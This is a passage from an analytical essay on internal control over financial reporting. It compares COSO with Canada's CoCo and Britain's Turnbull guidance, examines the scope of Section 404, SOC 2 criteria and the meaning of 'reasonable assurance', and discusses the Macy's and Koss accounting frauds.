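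COSO could cite its survey to argue against replacing the framework. The result has some value as evidence, but many respondents already used the framework and would have had to pay to replace it.

### What an assessor can now measure

The 2013 framework improved agreement on what an assessment has to cover. Two assessors at the bicycle company must now both consider fraud, significant changes and controls over technology. If nobody there has ever thought about fraud, both should record a deficiency, and neither can pass the company even if the rest of its risk assessment is excellent. They can also agree on many facts, such as whether the company has an ethics policy or whether the monthly report to the audit committee stopped in June.

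With the templates, two assessors who reach opposite verdicts can compare their answers principle by principle, and may find that they differ only over the bonus plan. Under the 1992 text, they might have known only that they disagreed about whether the control environment was sound. COSO's worked cases could also be used to test auditors' judgment. Someone could give twenty auditors the facts about the bonus plan without COSO's answer and count how many called the deficiency major.

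Assessors would still have to judge how serious a deficiency is, whether other controls compensate for it, and when several small deficiencies add up to a major one. Those judgements usually decide the verdict. COSO set an exact rule for combining assessors' answers but did much less to make those answers consistent.

An exact rule can even magnify small differences between assessors. Suppose two assessors examine the same company, and each has a 3 percent chance of finding a major deficiency under any one principle. If all these judgements were independent, the two would agree about any single principle roughly 94 percent of the time. But each would pass the company only about 60 percent of the time (0.97¹⁷), and they would reach the same final verdict about 52 percent of the time. Real assessors look at the same evidence, so they would probably agree more often. But because one failed principle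 is enough to fail the company, two assessors can agree on sixteen of the seventeen and still reach opposite verdicts.

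## Canada's CoCo, Britain's Turnbull guidance and why COSO dominates

When the SEC declined to make COSO's framework compulsory in 2003, it named two other suitable frameworks in a footnote: CoCo, written by Canadian accountants, and the Turnbull guidance, written by English accountants. Both resemble COSO's framework in content, but their purposes differ. CoCo is a broad set of aids to judgement, and Turnbull is guidance for directors on reviewing their company's controls.

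### Control as support for people

Canada's CoCo framework is named after the Criteria of Control Board of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants, which published it as *Guidance on Control* in 1995. *Internal Controls* (2006), by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), compares it with COSO's framework and the Turnbull guidance. CoCo defines control as the elements of an organisation, including its resources, systems, culture and tasks, that together "support people in the achievement of the organization's objectives". This definition starts with the individual employee, whereas COSO defines control as a process that people carry out.

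CoCo has twenty criteria in four groups:

- Purpose covers objectives, risks and opportunities, policies, plans and performance targets.
- Commitment covers ethical values, staff policies, authority, accountability and mutual trust.
- Capability covers knowledge, skills and tools, communication, information, coordination and control activities.
- Monitoring and learning covers watching for changes inside and outside the organisation, comparing performance with targets, challenging assumptions, reassessing information needs, following up, and assessing control itself.

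Suppose a warehouse worker at the bicycle manufacturer notices that a delivery of tubing is forty lengths short. He signs for the full amount anyway, because managers blamed the last person who reported a shortage. COSO's first principle is that the organisation "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values", and an assessor might be satisfied with an ethics policy, training and a record of discipline. CoCo covers ethical values too, but it also includes "mutual trust", so an assessor using it would have to find out whether warehouse staff expect a fair hearing. The worker signed the false record because he didn't expect one. A careful assessor using COSO could also discover this under the principle on internal communication, but COSO's principles don't mention trust.

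CoCo's point about challenging assumptions is similarly useful. If the company has relied for years on a subcontractor's own count of the tubing it stores, COSO's principle on significant change would not prompt anyone to review that reliance, because nothing has changed.

CoCo is therefore arguably more complete than COSO, but probably harder to measure against. Two assessors can easily agree on how many employees have signed an ethics policy. They would have to interview employees to judge trust, and those who distrust their managers may not admit it to an assessor the managers hired. According to IFAC, CoCo's criteria are not intended as "prescriptive minimum requirements", so the assessor must decide how much a failure on one of them matters.

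### A guide for the board's own review

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) published the British guidance in 1999 at the request of the London Stock Exchange. It is known as the Turnbull guidance, after Nigel Turnbull, who led the work. The guidance explained how directors could follow the Combined Code, Britain's governance code for listed companies, under which they had to review their controls at least once a year and tell shareholders that they had done so.

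The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the code, modestly revised the guidance in *Internal Control* (2005). Under the revised guidance, a control system reflects the company's control environment and includes control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. These are four of COSO's five components under almost the same names. The fifth, risk assessment, appears throughout the document, because the board decides which risks the company faces, which it is willing to bear, and whether a control is worth its cost. The board also designs its own review process. An appendix suggests questions for directors to ask, such as whether the company has communicated clear objectives to its staff.

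Directors had to form their own view of whether the controls were effective, but they did not have to publish it. They had to confirm that the company had a continuing process for managing significant risks and that they regularly reviewed it. The 2005 revision also required them to confirm that the company had taken, or was taking, the necessary action on any significant failings. Suppose the bicycle company's directors discovered in November that one clerk could invent a supplier and pay it. They could remove her access to payments and report that they had taken the necessary action. Shareholders might never learn what had been wrong, or whether the directors thought the controls as a whole were effective.

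The FRC considered requiring a public verdict like the American one and decided against it. Most investors who commented were opposed, mainly because of the cost. ICAEW (2006) set out three further objections in a letter to the SEC:

- Outside financial reporting, the right response to a risk depends on how much risk the company wants to take, so there is no objective standard of effectiveness.
- Readers could take "effective" to mean that nothing can go wrong.
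- Companies might concentrate on complying with the rule instead of managing their risks.

The first objection is a good one, but it is much weaker for financial reporting, where a regulator can ask whether a large error could get into the accounts. The second is a reason to explain the word, and it applies equally to an auditor's opinion on the accounts. ICAEW also observed that British shareholders have stronger rights under company law than American ones. Having these other ways to hold directors to account may partly explain why British shareholders were content with a private assessment.

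The FRC's *Review of the Turnbull Guidance on Internal Control* (2005) reported broad support for the guidance. In a telephone survey, 73 percent of company directors said it had helped improve risk management and control at their company, and 89 percent thought a company could adapt it fairly or very well to its own circumstances. This suggests boards found Turnbull useful, although the directors were partly judging their own work. The survey did not test whether two boards would reach the same conclusion about the same company. Some respondents complained that companies' disclosures had become standardised, and the Association of British Insurers thought the guidance had been less successful at producing meaningful disclosures.

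ICAEW described the Turnbull guidance as "not driven by the needs of third party verification and reporting". That may be why directors liked it, but it makes the guidance an odd choice of criteria for an auditor.

### How the SEC filled the gap

In another footnote to its 2003 release, the SEC acknowledged that some foreign frameworks do not require a statement about effectiveness. It told managers who rely on one of these frameworks that they must still "state affirmatively" whether their controls are effective. In December 2004 the FRC published a guide to using Turnbull for Section 404. ICAEW's *Turnbull report*, a library page on the guidance, lists the guide among the related documents.

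Suppose the bicycle manufacturer is a British company with shares listed in both London and New York. It would start with the Turnbull review, which covers all material controls, and narrow it to those that affect the published accounts. After testing them, it would apply the SEC's definition of a material weakness. If it found one, it would have to disclose the weakness in its American report and call the controls ineffective. In its British report, it could comply by saying only that the board had completed its review and was taking the necessary action.

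This arrangement keeps American reports uniform, but companies then use Turnbull mostly to decide what to examine, while the SEC's rule determines whether they can call their controls effective. The same is largely true of CoCo, and of COSO when a company uses it for Section 404. The choice of framework may therefore affect the conclusion less than the definition of a material weakness does.

It also suggests that the SEC did not set a high standard for "suitable". The SEC accepted the Turnbull guidance, which lets each board define its own review, and did not explain how that permits consistent measurement. For Canada, it cited *Guidance on Assessing Control*, not the 1995 text that set out CoCo's criteria.

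The table compares the three frameworks on the SEC's four attributes, using the current version of COSO and the 2005 version of Turnbull.

| Attribute | COSO | CoCo | Turnbull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free from bias | Five American associations sponsor it, none representing investors; COSO consulted the public on drafts | An accountants' institute wrote it | An accountants' institute wrote it; the FRC consulted companies and investors before revising it |
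| Reasonably consistent measurement | Exact rule for combining answers, but no clear line for a major deficiency | Twenty criteria, some about trust and values, with no set minimum | Each board designs its review and decides which failings are significant |
| Complete | Seventeen principles, including fraud and technology | Probably the broadest, since it adds trust and the challenging of assumptions | Covers all material controls, but only in outline |
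| Relevant to financial reporting | Reporting is one of its three categories of objective | Covers the whole organisation, so the assessor must pick out financial reporting | Covers reporting as one part of business risk |

COSO does best on measurement, largely because of its 2013 revision. When the SEC accepted all three frameworks in 2003, CoCo's twenty criteria arguably gave an assessor a more definite list than COSO's five components.

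### Why companies chose COSO

In 2006 the SEC asked, without giving percentages, why "the majority" of companies that had completed an assessment, including foreign ones, had chosen COSO over alternatives such as Turnbull. The Hundred Group represents finance directors of large British companies, who already followed Turnbull at home and so had more reason than most to use it. In its reply, *Appendix to Concept Release Letter*, the group reported that most foreign companies "felt compelled to accept COSO". It blamed pressure from auditors and from other companies registered in the United States, and the wider use of COSO and its supporting guidance. This is one group's account, but its members had little to gain by inventing it.

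The SEC's decision to put COSO in the main text and its rivals in a footnote probably mattered less. All three were equally lawful, and in 2006 the SEC encouraged companies to look at the alternatives and encouraged others to develop new ones. The Institute of Management Accountants, the COSO sponsor that had criticised the framework, responded with draft guidance for use with Canadian and British criteria as well as COSO's. The SEC's definition of internal control over financial reporting did give COSO an advantage, because it borrowed much of COSO's language and so left managers who used COSO with less to translate into the SEC's terms.

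Auditors had more influence. The PCAOB had based its first standard for control audits on COSO, and Deloitte (2006) told the SEC that this standard had become the "de facto guidance" for companies' own assessments. A company that copied its auditor's approach was therefore already using much of COSO, whichever framework it preferred. British companies could not easily avoid this by hiring a London firm. ICAEW (2007) complained of the standard's "pervasive impact" on the methods of the global audit networks. Training also spread COSO; for example, *Internal Control Reporting* (2004), an early practice guide to Section 404, introduced readers to the framework's components and main characteristics.

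Using an uncommon framework is also expensive. Suppose the bicycle company's finance director thinks CoCo would save her $30,000 a year in work. Her auditor's forms and training follow COSO, so his team would have to match CoCo's twenty criteria to COSO's components, and might charge $80,000 for the extra time. If a fraud later came to light, the directors would also have to explain why they had picked a framework that hardly anyone else used. She would sensibly choose COSO, even if she thought CoCo was better. Her auditor would then have another client using COSO, and so less reason to learn other frameworks.

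Comparability has a similar effect, since a company that names the same framework as its competitors at least appears easier to compare.

### Popularity as evidence of quality

All these pressures would favour COSO even if it were somewhat worse than its rivals, so its wide use doesn't show that it is better. In the foreword to the 2013 edition, COSO described the original framework as having "gained broad acceptance". Most of that acceptance among American companies came only after Section 404.

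Choices made without that pressure are better evidence of COSO's merits. In 2005 Hong Kong's accountants' institute, which the SEC's rule did not bind, wrote a guide to internal control at the invitation of the local stock exchange. According to IFAC, the institute drew on Turnbull but took its definition of internal control, and parts of its conceptual framework, from COSO. This suggests that COSO explains internal control well, but not that different assessors using it would reach the same verdict.

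Companies' choice of framework could not easily provide that evidence either. Managers choose the framework and auditors influence the choice, but shareholders bear much of the harm if the criteria are too vague. Shareholders will rarely notice the vagueness, because only one auditor reports on each company and nobody sees what a second would have concluded. Companies could therefore keep using a framework for decades even if it measured controls poorly.

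The frameworks are also so similar that we can infer little about the others from the choice of one. The Hundred Group thought that COSO's rivals were based on COSO's principles, and saw no particular benefit in developing more similar frameworks. It wanted COSO to keep improving its own framework.

### What became of CoCo and Turnbull

CoCo seems to have lost influence first. IFAC's 2006 survey described recent work on Turnbull and a new COSO framework for risk management, but no revision of CoCo. The Canadian institute that published CoCo has since merged into Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada.

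The FRC replaced Turnbull in September 2014 with broader guidance on risk management. IAS Plus' *Guidance on internal control and risk management* describes the new guidance as a suitable framework for American reporting and cites the SEC as its authority. But the SEC's 2003 footnote names the Turnbull Report, so this reading would extend the SEC's approval to guidance that did not exist in 2003.

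Britain has since moved towards the public verdict on internal control that it rejected in 2005. In 2018 an independent review of the FRC called for serious consideration of stronger internal control rules, drawing on lessons from Sarbanes-Oxley. The audit firm EY notes that the eventual changes came through the governance code instead of legislation. Provision 29 of the 2024 code asks boards to declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. According to the Chartered IIA's *UK Corporate Governance Code Provision 29*, the provision applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and companies may explain why they have not complied.

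The FRC still avoids detailed criteria. Its guidance is not meant as a "tick-box list of actions" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *UK corporate governance code guidance*), so each board will have to decide much of what "effective" requires. The first declarations are due in 2027. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* reports that companies already subject to Sarbanes-Oxley are building on their current approach. For most of them that approach is COSO, so the new rule may increase COSO's use in Britain.

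## From three objectives to one: how Section 404 narrowed the framework

A British board that makes the new declaration has to consider its operational and compliance controls as well as its financial ones. An American company's Section 404 report covers only the controls over its published accounts, although COSO wrote its framework for operations, reporting and compliance alike. This mismatch affects two of the four attributes of suitable criteria, relevance and completeness. Much of the framework has little to do with the accounts, so its relevance depends on the assessor picking out the right part. A report limited to those controls omits many things that could ruin a company, so a reader may think it incomplete. Whether either complaint is fair depends on the report's intended subject, which the SEC has defined.

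### The SEC's definition

Under the SEC's 2003 rule, internal control over financial reporting is a process that the chief executive and finance chief design or supervise, and that the board, managers and staff carry out. Its purpose is to give reasonable assurance that the published financial statements are reliable and follow accounting principles. The definition has three further clauses:

- The company keeps records that accurately and fairly reflect, in reasonable detail, its transactions and what it does with its assets. If the bicycle manufacturer sells an old welding machine, its books should show the sale.
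- There is reasonable assurance that staff record transactions as the financial statements require, and that the company receives and spends money only as managers and directors have authorised. A payment to an invented supplier breaks this rule.
- There is reasonable assurance that the company will prevent, or detect in good time, any unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of its assets that could have a material effect on the statements.

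A few commenters wanted the SEC's definition of internal control to cover corporate governance and the management of all a company's risks. The SEC agreed that these were important but declined because Section 404 concentrates on financial reporting, many commenters had said that even the narrower definition would be expensive, and independent accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting.

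The first reason is close to decisive because Congress wrote "procedures for financial reporting" into the statute. The costs that companies reported in the first year support the second reason. The third is weaker because auditors could have learned, and accountants now report on controls over computer security.

The narrowing also had a precedent. In 1949 the accountants' professional body defined internal control to include operational efficiency and obedience to company policy. Later standards separated "internal accounting controls" from "administrative controls", and only the first mattered to an audit. The profession dropped that distinction in 1988 and COSO's 1992 definition was broad again, so the SEC's narrowing in effect restored something like the earlier distinction.

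### How the protection of assets came back

COSO treated the protection of assets mainly as an operations objective. Auditors had once considered it a primary aim of accounting control, but in 1988 they reduced it to one of a company's control procedures, and COSO followed them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, however, requires companies to allow access to assets only as management authorises, so a manager could report effective controls under COSO without having considered everything the act required.

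The General Accounting Office (GAO) objected within weeks of the framework's publication. Its *Comments on Treadway Commission's Report on Internal Controls* (1992) criticised COSO for excluding the safeguarding of assets from financial reporting controls, not encouraging companies to evaluate their controls over compliance with laws, not calling for public reports on controls, and overlooking what an outside auditor could contribute.

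COSO's chairman, Robert May, replied that the GAO was faulting the report for not echoing "the priorities of one organization". *The name of the GAO's game is more legislation*, an account by the finance executives' association FEI, quotes Gaylen Larson, who chaired the project's advisory council. Larson believed the GAO really wanted to extend the outside auditor's role to examining controls, and Congress required much the same thing ten years later. FEI sponsors COSO, so its account gives one side's version, but it is consistent with the GAO's own list of complaints.

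In its 1994 addendum, COSO kept its 1992 definition of internal control but accepted that readers would reasonably expect a management report to cover theft and misuse of assets. The addendum supplied the wording of the SEC's third clause. COSO still kept safeguarding under operations, and during the 2013 revision it declined some commenters' requests for a separate category.

### The fence and the gatekeeper

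The third clause covers less than it seems to. The SEC explained why using COSO's example of a stockroom with a fence and a gatekeeper who checks that each removal is authorised.

Suppose the bicycle manufacturer's records show $2 million of steel tubing, and thieves take $300,000 worth in May. If staff count the tubing just before every quarterly and annual report, they will discover the loss in June and the accountants will record it. The accounts will be right no matter how bad the fence was, so the fence and the gatekeeper are operations controls.

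Now suppose staff count the tubing only in December, and the company prepares its June report from running stock records. Nobody recorded the theft, so the report overstates stock and profit by $300,000. The fence and the gatekeeper are then also controls over financial reporting, because the company relies on them, together with its controls over the stock records, to keep the June figure right. The December count will correct the annual accounts, but the definition of a material weakness that the SEC added to its rules in 2007 also covers interim statements. If $300,000 is material and the fence still has a hole at year-end, management may have to call its controls ineffective.

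The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the first standard for these audits, contained a similar example. If a company's inventory tags fail to prevent a theft but a timely count keeps the accounts correct, the failure is not a material weakness. A company could therefore suffer thefts every quarter and still have effective controls, as long as it recorded and disclosed each loss. COSO argued in the addendum that readers would then learn of the losses from the accounts and could consider whether action was needed. This is a reasonable answer for shareholders, who can question the board or sell their shares.

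### What a Section 404 report leaves out

The answer is much less satisfactory when the people harmed are not shareholders. If the bicycle manufacturer stops testing its brakes, riders may be injured. Section 404 requires management to consider whether the company properly estimates and records the cost of their claims, but not whether anyone tests the brakes. Most legal compliance is outside management's report for the same reason. A company that dumps solvent in a river must account for a likely fine, but its managers do not have to assess the controls that should have stopped the dumping.

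The PCAOB's 2004 standard also excluded disaster planning, because plans for future disasters do not affect a company's current ability to keep its books. COSO had never counted strategy as part of internal control. In 2013 it considered adding strategic objectives but decided that they belonged in its separate risk management framework.

In 2024, a federal court set a similar limit on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. SolarWinds sells network management software, and hackers had inserted a vulnerability into its main product that exposed up to 18,000 customers. The SEC argued that the company's poor computer security broke the act's rule on access to assets. Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024) report in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* that the judge dismissed this claim because the rule concerns only financial accounting. He warned that the SEC's reading could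 let it regulate the choice of padlocks for storage sheds and safety measures at water parks. The three lawyers, whose firm had argued against that reading on behalf of business groups, welcomed the decision.

The ruling did not concern Section 404, but the SEC had said its 2003 definition was consistent with the same provision of the act. So a company could have effective controls over financial reporting and still leave its customers badly exposed. But weak passwords on the ledger would count against the company's controls, because someone could exploit them to change the accounts.

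### Why the accounts are easier to judge

The narrower scope gives an assessor a definite kind of error to look for. COSO sets out a group of claims, or assertions, that managers make whenever they publish accounts. If the bicycle manufacturer reports $12 million of sales, it is claiming that those sales happened, that it has left none out, that the amounts are right, and that it has described them properly. When it reports assets, it also claims to own them. Each claim can be false in a recognisable way, and the assessor can ask which control would catch the error.

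She also gets a threshold, materiality, which an error meets if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. COSO's points of focus under Principle 6, on stating objectives clearly, use materiality for financial reports and other measures of acceptable variation for all other objectives.

| Objective | Main source of the standard | Acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published financial reports | Accounting standards | Materiality |
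| Published non-financial reports | Laws and outside standards | The precision that users need, based on outside criteria |
| Operations | Management's own choices | Variation that management accepts |
| Compliance | Laws and regulations | Variation that management accepts |

Managers have the least freedom in the first row, where COSO allows them to accept a risk to the published accounts only if that risk could not lead to a material error, alone or combined with others. For operations and internal reports, COSO lets senior managers, with board oversight, set their own criteria for judging how serious a deficiency is.

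Materiality makes even vague principles easier to apply. Leech had objected that COSO offers few specifics for judging whether accounting staff are competent enough. Suppose the bicycle manufacturer's chief accountant has never dealt with three-year service plans, and the company sells $900,000 of them on the first day of the year. It should record $300,000 as revenue that year. If she records all $900,000, she overstates revenue by $600,000. If errors above $250,000 are material, her inexperience matters a great deal unless somebody checks her work. If the company had sold only $90,000 of plans, the same mistake would have overstated revenue by $60,000, and two assessors could probably agree that her inexperience was not a material weakness on its own.

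They could still disagree about how likely she is to make the mistake, and auditors do not always set materiality at the same level. But they would be arguing about a particular error and an amount of money. If "competent" were not defined in relation to a financial report, it could mean almost anything, from running a department cheaply to keeping staff happy.

Errors in a set of accounts are all measured in money, so an assessor can add a $150,000 error in stock to a $130,000 error in sales and compare the total with the company's profit. This is how several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness. Few other subjects allow errors to be added this way, and AI safety has no agreed unit of error.

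### COSO's principles applied to computer systems

Accountants who report on computer security don't have this anchor. Suppose the bicycle manufacturer hires an outside firm to run its payroll. The manufacturer can't easily inspect the firm's systems, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the firm's controls. The accountant judges those controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020).

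The AICPA built these criteria on COSO's seventeen principles. It supplemented Principle 12, on policies and procedures, with criteria for controlling access to systems and buildings, running systems and detecting problems, managing changes, and reducing the risks from disruptions and suppliers. The principles and these additions are enough for a report on security, but the other four subjects in the title need further criteria. The AICPA presumably added so much because it thought Principle 12 was not specific enough by itself.

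The additions do make the assessor's work more definite. One criterion requires a firm to remove a user's login when the user is no longer authorised to have access. Two accountants could check the access records of the forty people who left the payroll firm last year and both find that three could still log in a month later, whereas under Principle 12 alone, one of them might not have checked.

They could still disagree about whether three out of forty is a failure. Many of the criteria require controls good enough "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 report those objectives come largely from the firm's commitments to its customers, along with any relevant laws and industry guidelines. The AICPA states that its availability category sets no minimum level of performance. Two firms could both pass even if one promises that its system will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows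 almost nine hours of failure a year, and the other promises 95 percent, which allows about eighteen days.

Judging a firm by its own promises is still useful to customers who know what it promised. In the SolarWinds case, the claims that survived were based on the company's published description of its security, which the SEC alleged its managers knew to be false. A type 2 SOC 2 report, the fuller kind, also describes the accountant's tests and their results. The bicycle manufacturer can read that three former employees still had access and decide whether that is acceptable. A shareholder who reads only a one-word verdict on financial controls cannot make that kind of judgment.

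The AICPA consulted the public on its criteria and concluded that they are suitable. Under its own attestation standards, criteria from a body its council has designated are suitable "by definition". The AICPA's case has the same weakness as the SEC's case for COSO, since neither required a test of whether accountants using the criteria agree with one another. The current edition, AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023), updates the points of focus, but firms still do not have to meet each one.

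### Sustainability reports

Since the 2013 revision, COSO's reporting category has also covered non-financial reports, on subjects such as pollution and working conditions. In 2023, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control over Sustainability Reporting (ICSR)*, which explains how to apply all seventeen principles to these reports. COSO labels the guidance non-authoritative. Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor and a COSO board member, called it a "clear road map" in Journal of Accountancy's *COSO releases internal control guidance for sustainability reporting* (2023).

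The guidance is more cautious, reporting that few best practices existed and that few organisations had effective, integrated controls over this information. Companies often kept the data in spreadsheets with few formal controls. Much of it came from outside the company or depended on estimates, and a single report could include dozens or hundreds of measures.

Suppose the bicycle manufacturer reports 5,000 tonnes of carbon emissions and seventeen factory injuries, when the true figures are 5,200 and nineteen. An assessor can't add 200 tonnes to two injuries, and has no profit figure to compare them with. An investor might ignore both errors, while a trade union would care a good deal about the injuries. COSO's principles can help the assessor find out why the errors happened, for instance because nobody checked a supplier's figures, but she needs another source to judge whether they are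 serious.

The paper suggests concentrating on "decision usefulness", meaning a small set of measures that matter most to the organisation's success. This is practical advice for a manager with hundreds of figures and a limited budget, but it leaves much of the choice to the company. Unless a law or reporting standard requires the injury count, the bicycle manufacturer could decide that emissions matter more to its success and have few or no controls over the accuracy of the injury count.

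## What "reasonable assurance" promises, and whether it can be shown wrong

When the bicycle manufacturer calls its controls over financial reporting effective, its managers claim that, on the last day of the fiscal year, they knew of no fault in the controls that left a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through. They do not promise that the accounts are right or that nobody is stealing. COSO says more generally that an effective system reduces the risk of missing an objective "to an acceptable level" and gives directors and senior managers reasonable assurance, but that "even an effective system of internal control can experience a failure". Since a failure is compatible with an "effective" verdict, a shareholder may fairly ask what evidence would count against one.

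### The limits on any control system

COSO warns that internal control is "not a panacea". Some events are beyond any manager's power, and no system always does what its designers intended. The usual limits are easy to picture at the bicycle company:

- Faulty judgement: the controller expects 2 percent of customers not to pay, and 8 percent don't.
- Breakdowns: a temporary clerk misunderstands the evening list of mismatched invoices and throws it away.
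- Management override: on 31 December the finance director tells a clerk to record January's sales early, and the clerk obeys.
- Collusion: a buyer and a warehouse worker both sign for tubing that never arrived. The software finds that the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree, and releases the payment.
- Outside events: a supplier's factory burns down and the company misses its production target.
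- Cost: a third accounts clerk would cost $50,000 a year and might prevent $5,000 of errors.

COSO's 2013 list of limits omits cost and includes unsuitable objectives, though COSO still lets management weigh costs against benefits when it chooses controls.

Not all of these are good excuses in a Section 404 report. Override and collusion often explain why a company's accounts were wrong. Outside events rarely do, because a fire can ruin a production plan without stopping the accountants from recording the loss.

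COSO says reasonable assurance does not mean that controls will fail often, because controls overlap and people notice problems in their ordinary work. If the buyer and the warehouse worker get their false delivery past the software, someone else may still notice at the December stock count that the tubing is missing.

### What the phrase means in law

The legal meaning of reasonable assurance comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) explains that it is as much assurance as "prudent officials" would want when managing their own affairs. Prudent people don't spend $50,000 to save $5,000, so the congressional report on the act's 1988 amendments, which the SEC cites, lists the costs of compliance among the factors to weigh.

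The SEC calls reasonableness an objective standard, but one that allows a range of judgements rather than "a single conclusion or methodology". To show that the bicycle company's managers were wrong, a critic therefore has to show that no prudent official would have been satisfied, not just that she would have decided differently.

Controls may not be called effective if a material weakness exists, so a claim that they are effective is firmer than the word "reasonable" suggests. A fault is a material weakness if a material error is "reasonably possible" or "probable", terms the SEC took from an accounting standard. Calling controls effective therefore implies that a material error is less likely than "reasonably possible". But the SEC lets managers judge this likelihood without giving a percentage.

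The SEC called the inherent limits of internal control known features of financial reporting, but did not treat them as a complete excuse. It concluded that companies can design safeguards to reduce the risk, though not eliminate it. It includes controls over management override among those that managers may have to assess. If senior managers commit fraud of any size, the company has to consider whether the fraud indicates a material weakness.

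### Assurance for managers and assurance for readers

"Reasonable assurance" can mean the assurance that controls provide or the assurance that auditors obtain from their own work, and readers easily confuse the two. Controls give managers and directors assurance that the accounts will be right, while an auditor's opinion gives shareholders assurance that the controls were effective on a particular day.

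Suppose the auditor approves the bicycle company's controls in December and a material error turns up in the June accounts. The controls may have been good but missed one error. They may have already been bad in December, and the auditor's tests didn't reveal it. Or they may have been good in December and deteriorated by May, which her opinion didn't cover. A shareholder who knows only about the error can't tell which of these happened.

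Colonial Bank, an Alabama bank that failed in August 2009, shows why the difference matters. Collusion may help explain why the bank's controls failed, but it did not excuse the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, from doing a proper audit. According to Legal Newsline, the chairman of a mortgage lender had drawn bank employees into a fraud. The FDIC (2012), as the failed bank's receiver, alleged serious gaps in the bank's controls and malpractice by the auditor. The firm's lawyer pointed out that the court had found that numerous employees interfered with the audits. Accounting Today's *PwC ordered to pay $625M in damages over bank's audit* reports that the judge still found the firm negligent, because it had not designed its audits to detect fraud or gathered enough evidence. The FDIC later settled with the firm for $335 million.

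### The objection that no failure could count

Leitch complained in 2006 that COSO in effect defined sufficient control as control that somebody finds sufficient. A critic can go further and argue that no event could disprove a verdict that controls are effective. Controls that catch an error count as effective, and if they miss one, it is because somebody made a mistake, colluded or overrode them, which COSO had already said could happen.

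The SEC's guidance partly supports the critic. When a company restates its accounts to correct a material error, managers must consider whether their original disclosures are now misleading, but the restatement alone does not require them to revisit their earlier conclusion about controls.

Defenders can reply that the limits are real and that promising more would be dishonest. COSO adds that some decisions look poor only with hindsight. This defense is correct but incomplete. A verdict about the risk of error can be right even if an error follows, just as a forecast of a 5 percent chance of rain can be right even if it rains.

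A hypothetical example shows how far each side is right. Suppose 1,000 companies report effective controls, and 950 of them are correct. Of those 950, 2 percent, or 19 companies, have a material error anyway. The other 50 have ineffective controls, and 30 percent of them, or 15 companies, have a material error. So 15 of the 34 companies with errors, or 44 percent, had ineffective controls. An error therefore doesn't prove that the verdict on a company's controls was wrong, but it raises the probability that it was from 5 percent to 44 percent, which is ample reason to investigate.

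A large group of verdicts is easier to test than a single verdict. If good controls let through errors at 2 percent of companies, then about 20 of every 1,000 companies correctly judged to have good controls should turn out to have errors, and 34 would be hard to explain by chance. But this test requires someone to set the expected rate beforehand. Neither COSO nor the SEC has done so, so much of the critics' objection still stands.

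### Macy's and the hidden delivery costs

The department-store chain Macy's originally reported that its controls were effective as of 3 February 2024. That December, Macy's (2024) disclosed that it had reassessed them as of the same date, using COSO's 2013 framework, and now considered them ineffective. A single employee had made false accounting entries and falsified the supporting documents, understating delivery costs from the fourth quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2024. Unnamed sources told NBC New York that the employee had first made a mistake and then hidden it. The chief executive said that the employee had acted alone and not for personal gain.

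Macy's management found a material weakness in the design of its controls, and most of the available evidence supports that finding. Management could have blamed an inherent limit of internal control instead, since forged documents can fool a conscientious reviewer. The company's filing also includes the usual warning that controls may not prevent or detect every misstatement.

One employee was enough to defeat the controls. Companies separate duties so that one person can't both make a false entry and supply the proof for it. The excuse of collusion applies only when two or more people are involved, and nothing in the company's account suggests that a senior manager ordered the entries.

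The false entries also went on for twelve quarters. A breakdown, such as a reviewer missing one month's check because of illness, would more likely have affected one or two.

The best evidence concerns the design of the controls. Macy's acknowledged that they did not allow for an employee getting around them, and that they lacked proper checks on whether the underlying information was reliable. These faults fall under COSO's Principle 8, on fraud, and Principle 13, on good-quality information, whose wording the filing closely follows. An assessor could have looked for both faults before anyone knew about the false entries by picking a manual entry for delivery costs, asking who supplied the supporting document, and checking whether anyone had confirmed it with the delivery company. The answers would have been the same whether or not the employee was honest, so this test doesn't rely on hindsight.

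Cost is not a convincing excuse either, because Macy's could apparently afford better controls. In its next annual report, the company said that it had redesigned the controls and that they were effective by 1 February 2025, and its auditor, KPMG, agreed. The new controls had not been running for long, however.

If the facts had been different, Macy's could have used this excuse to defend its original verdict, even with accounts that were just as wrong. Suppose a reviewer outside the accounts department had obtained statements directly from the delivery companies every quarter, compared them with the ledger and kept a record of the differences she investigated, but the employee had persuaded a friend at a delivery company to send her a false statement. The control would have been well designed and carried out, and two people would have had to conspire to defeat it.

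CNN (2024) reported that the company did not consider the false accounting material to its past statements, because the hidden costs were a small fraction of $4.36 billion in delivery expenses. Anyone who judged the controls only by the size of that error would have left the "effective" verdict in place. But under the SEC's guidance, the severity of a control deficiency depends on the misstatements it could allow rather than the ones that occurred.

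The Macy's case shows that a company can discover it was wrong to call its controls "effective," which counts against the strongest version of the critics' objection. But the standard warning about inherent limits did not help it do so. The annual report that announced the repaired controls lists "the circumvention or overriding of the system" among those limits, yet the company had just blamed circumvention on bad design. If another employee did the same thing the next year, managers could attribute it to either bad design or an inherent limit, and outsiders would need the details of the control to know which was right.

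### When collusion is a real but incomplete explanation

Koss, a small headphone maker, is a harder case because two of the inherent limits seem to apply. Its vice-president of finance, Sujata Sachdeva, stole more than $30 million between fiscal 2005 and December 2009. According to the SEC's 2011 complaint, a senior accountant helped her. This was collusion, and it involved one of the company's most senior finance officers.

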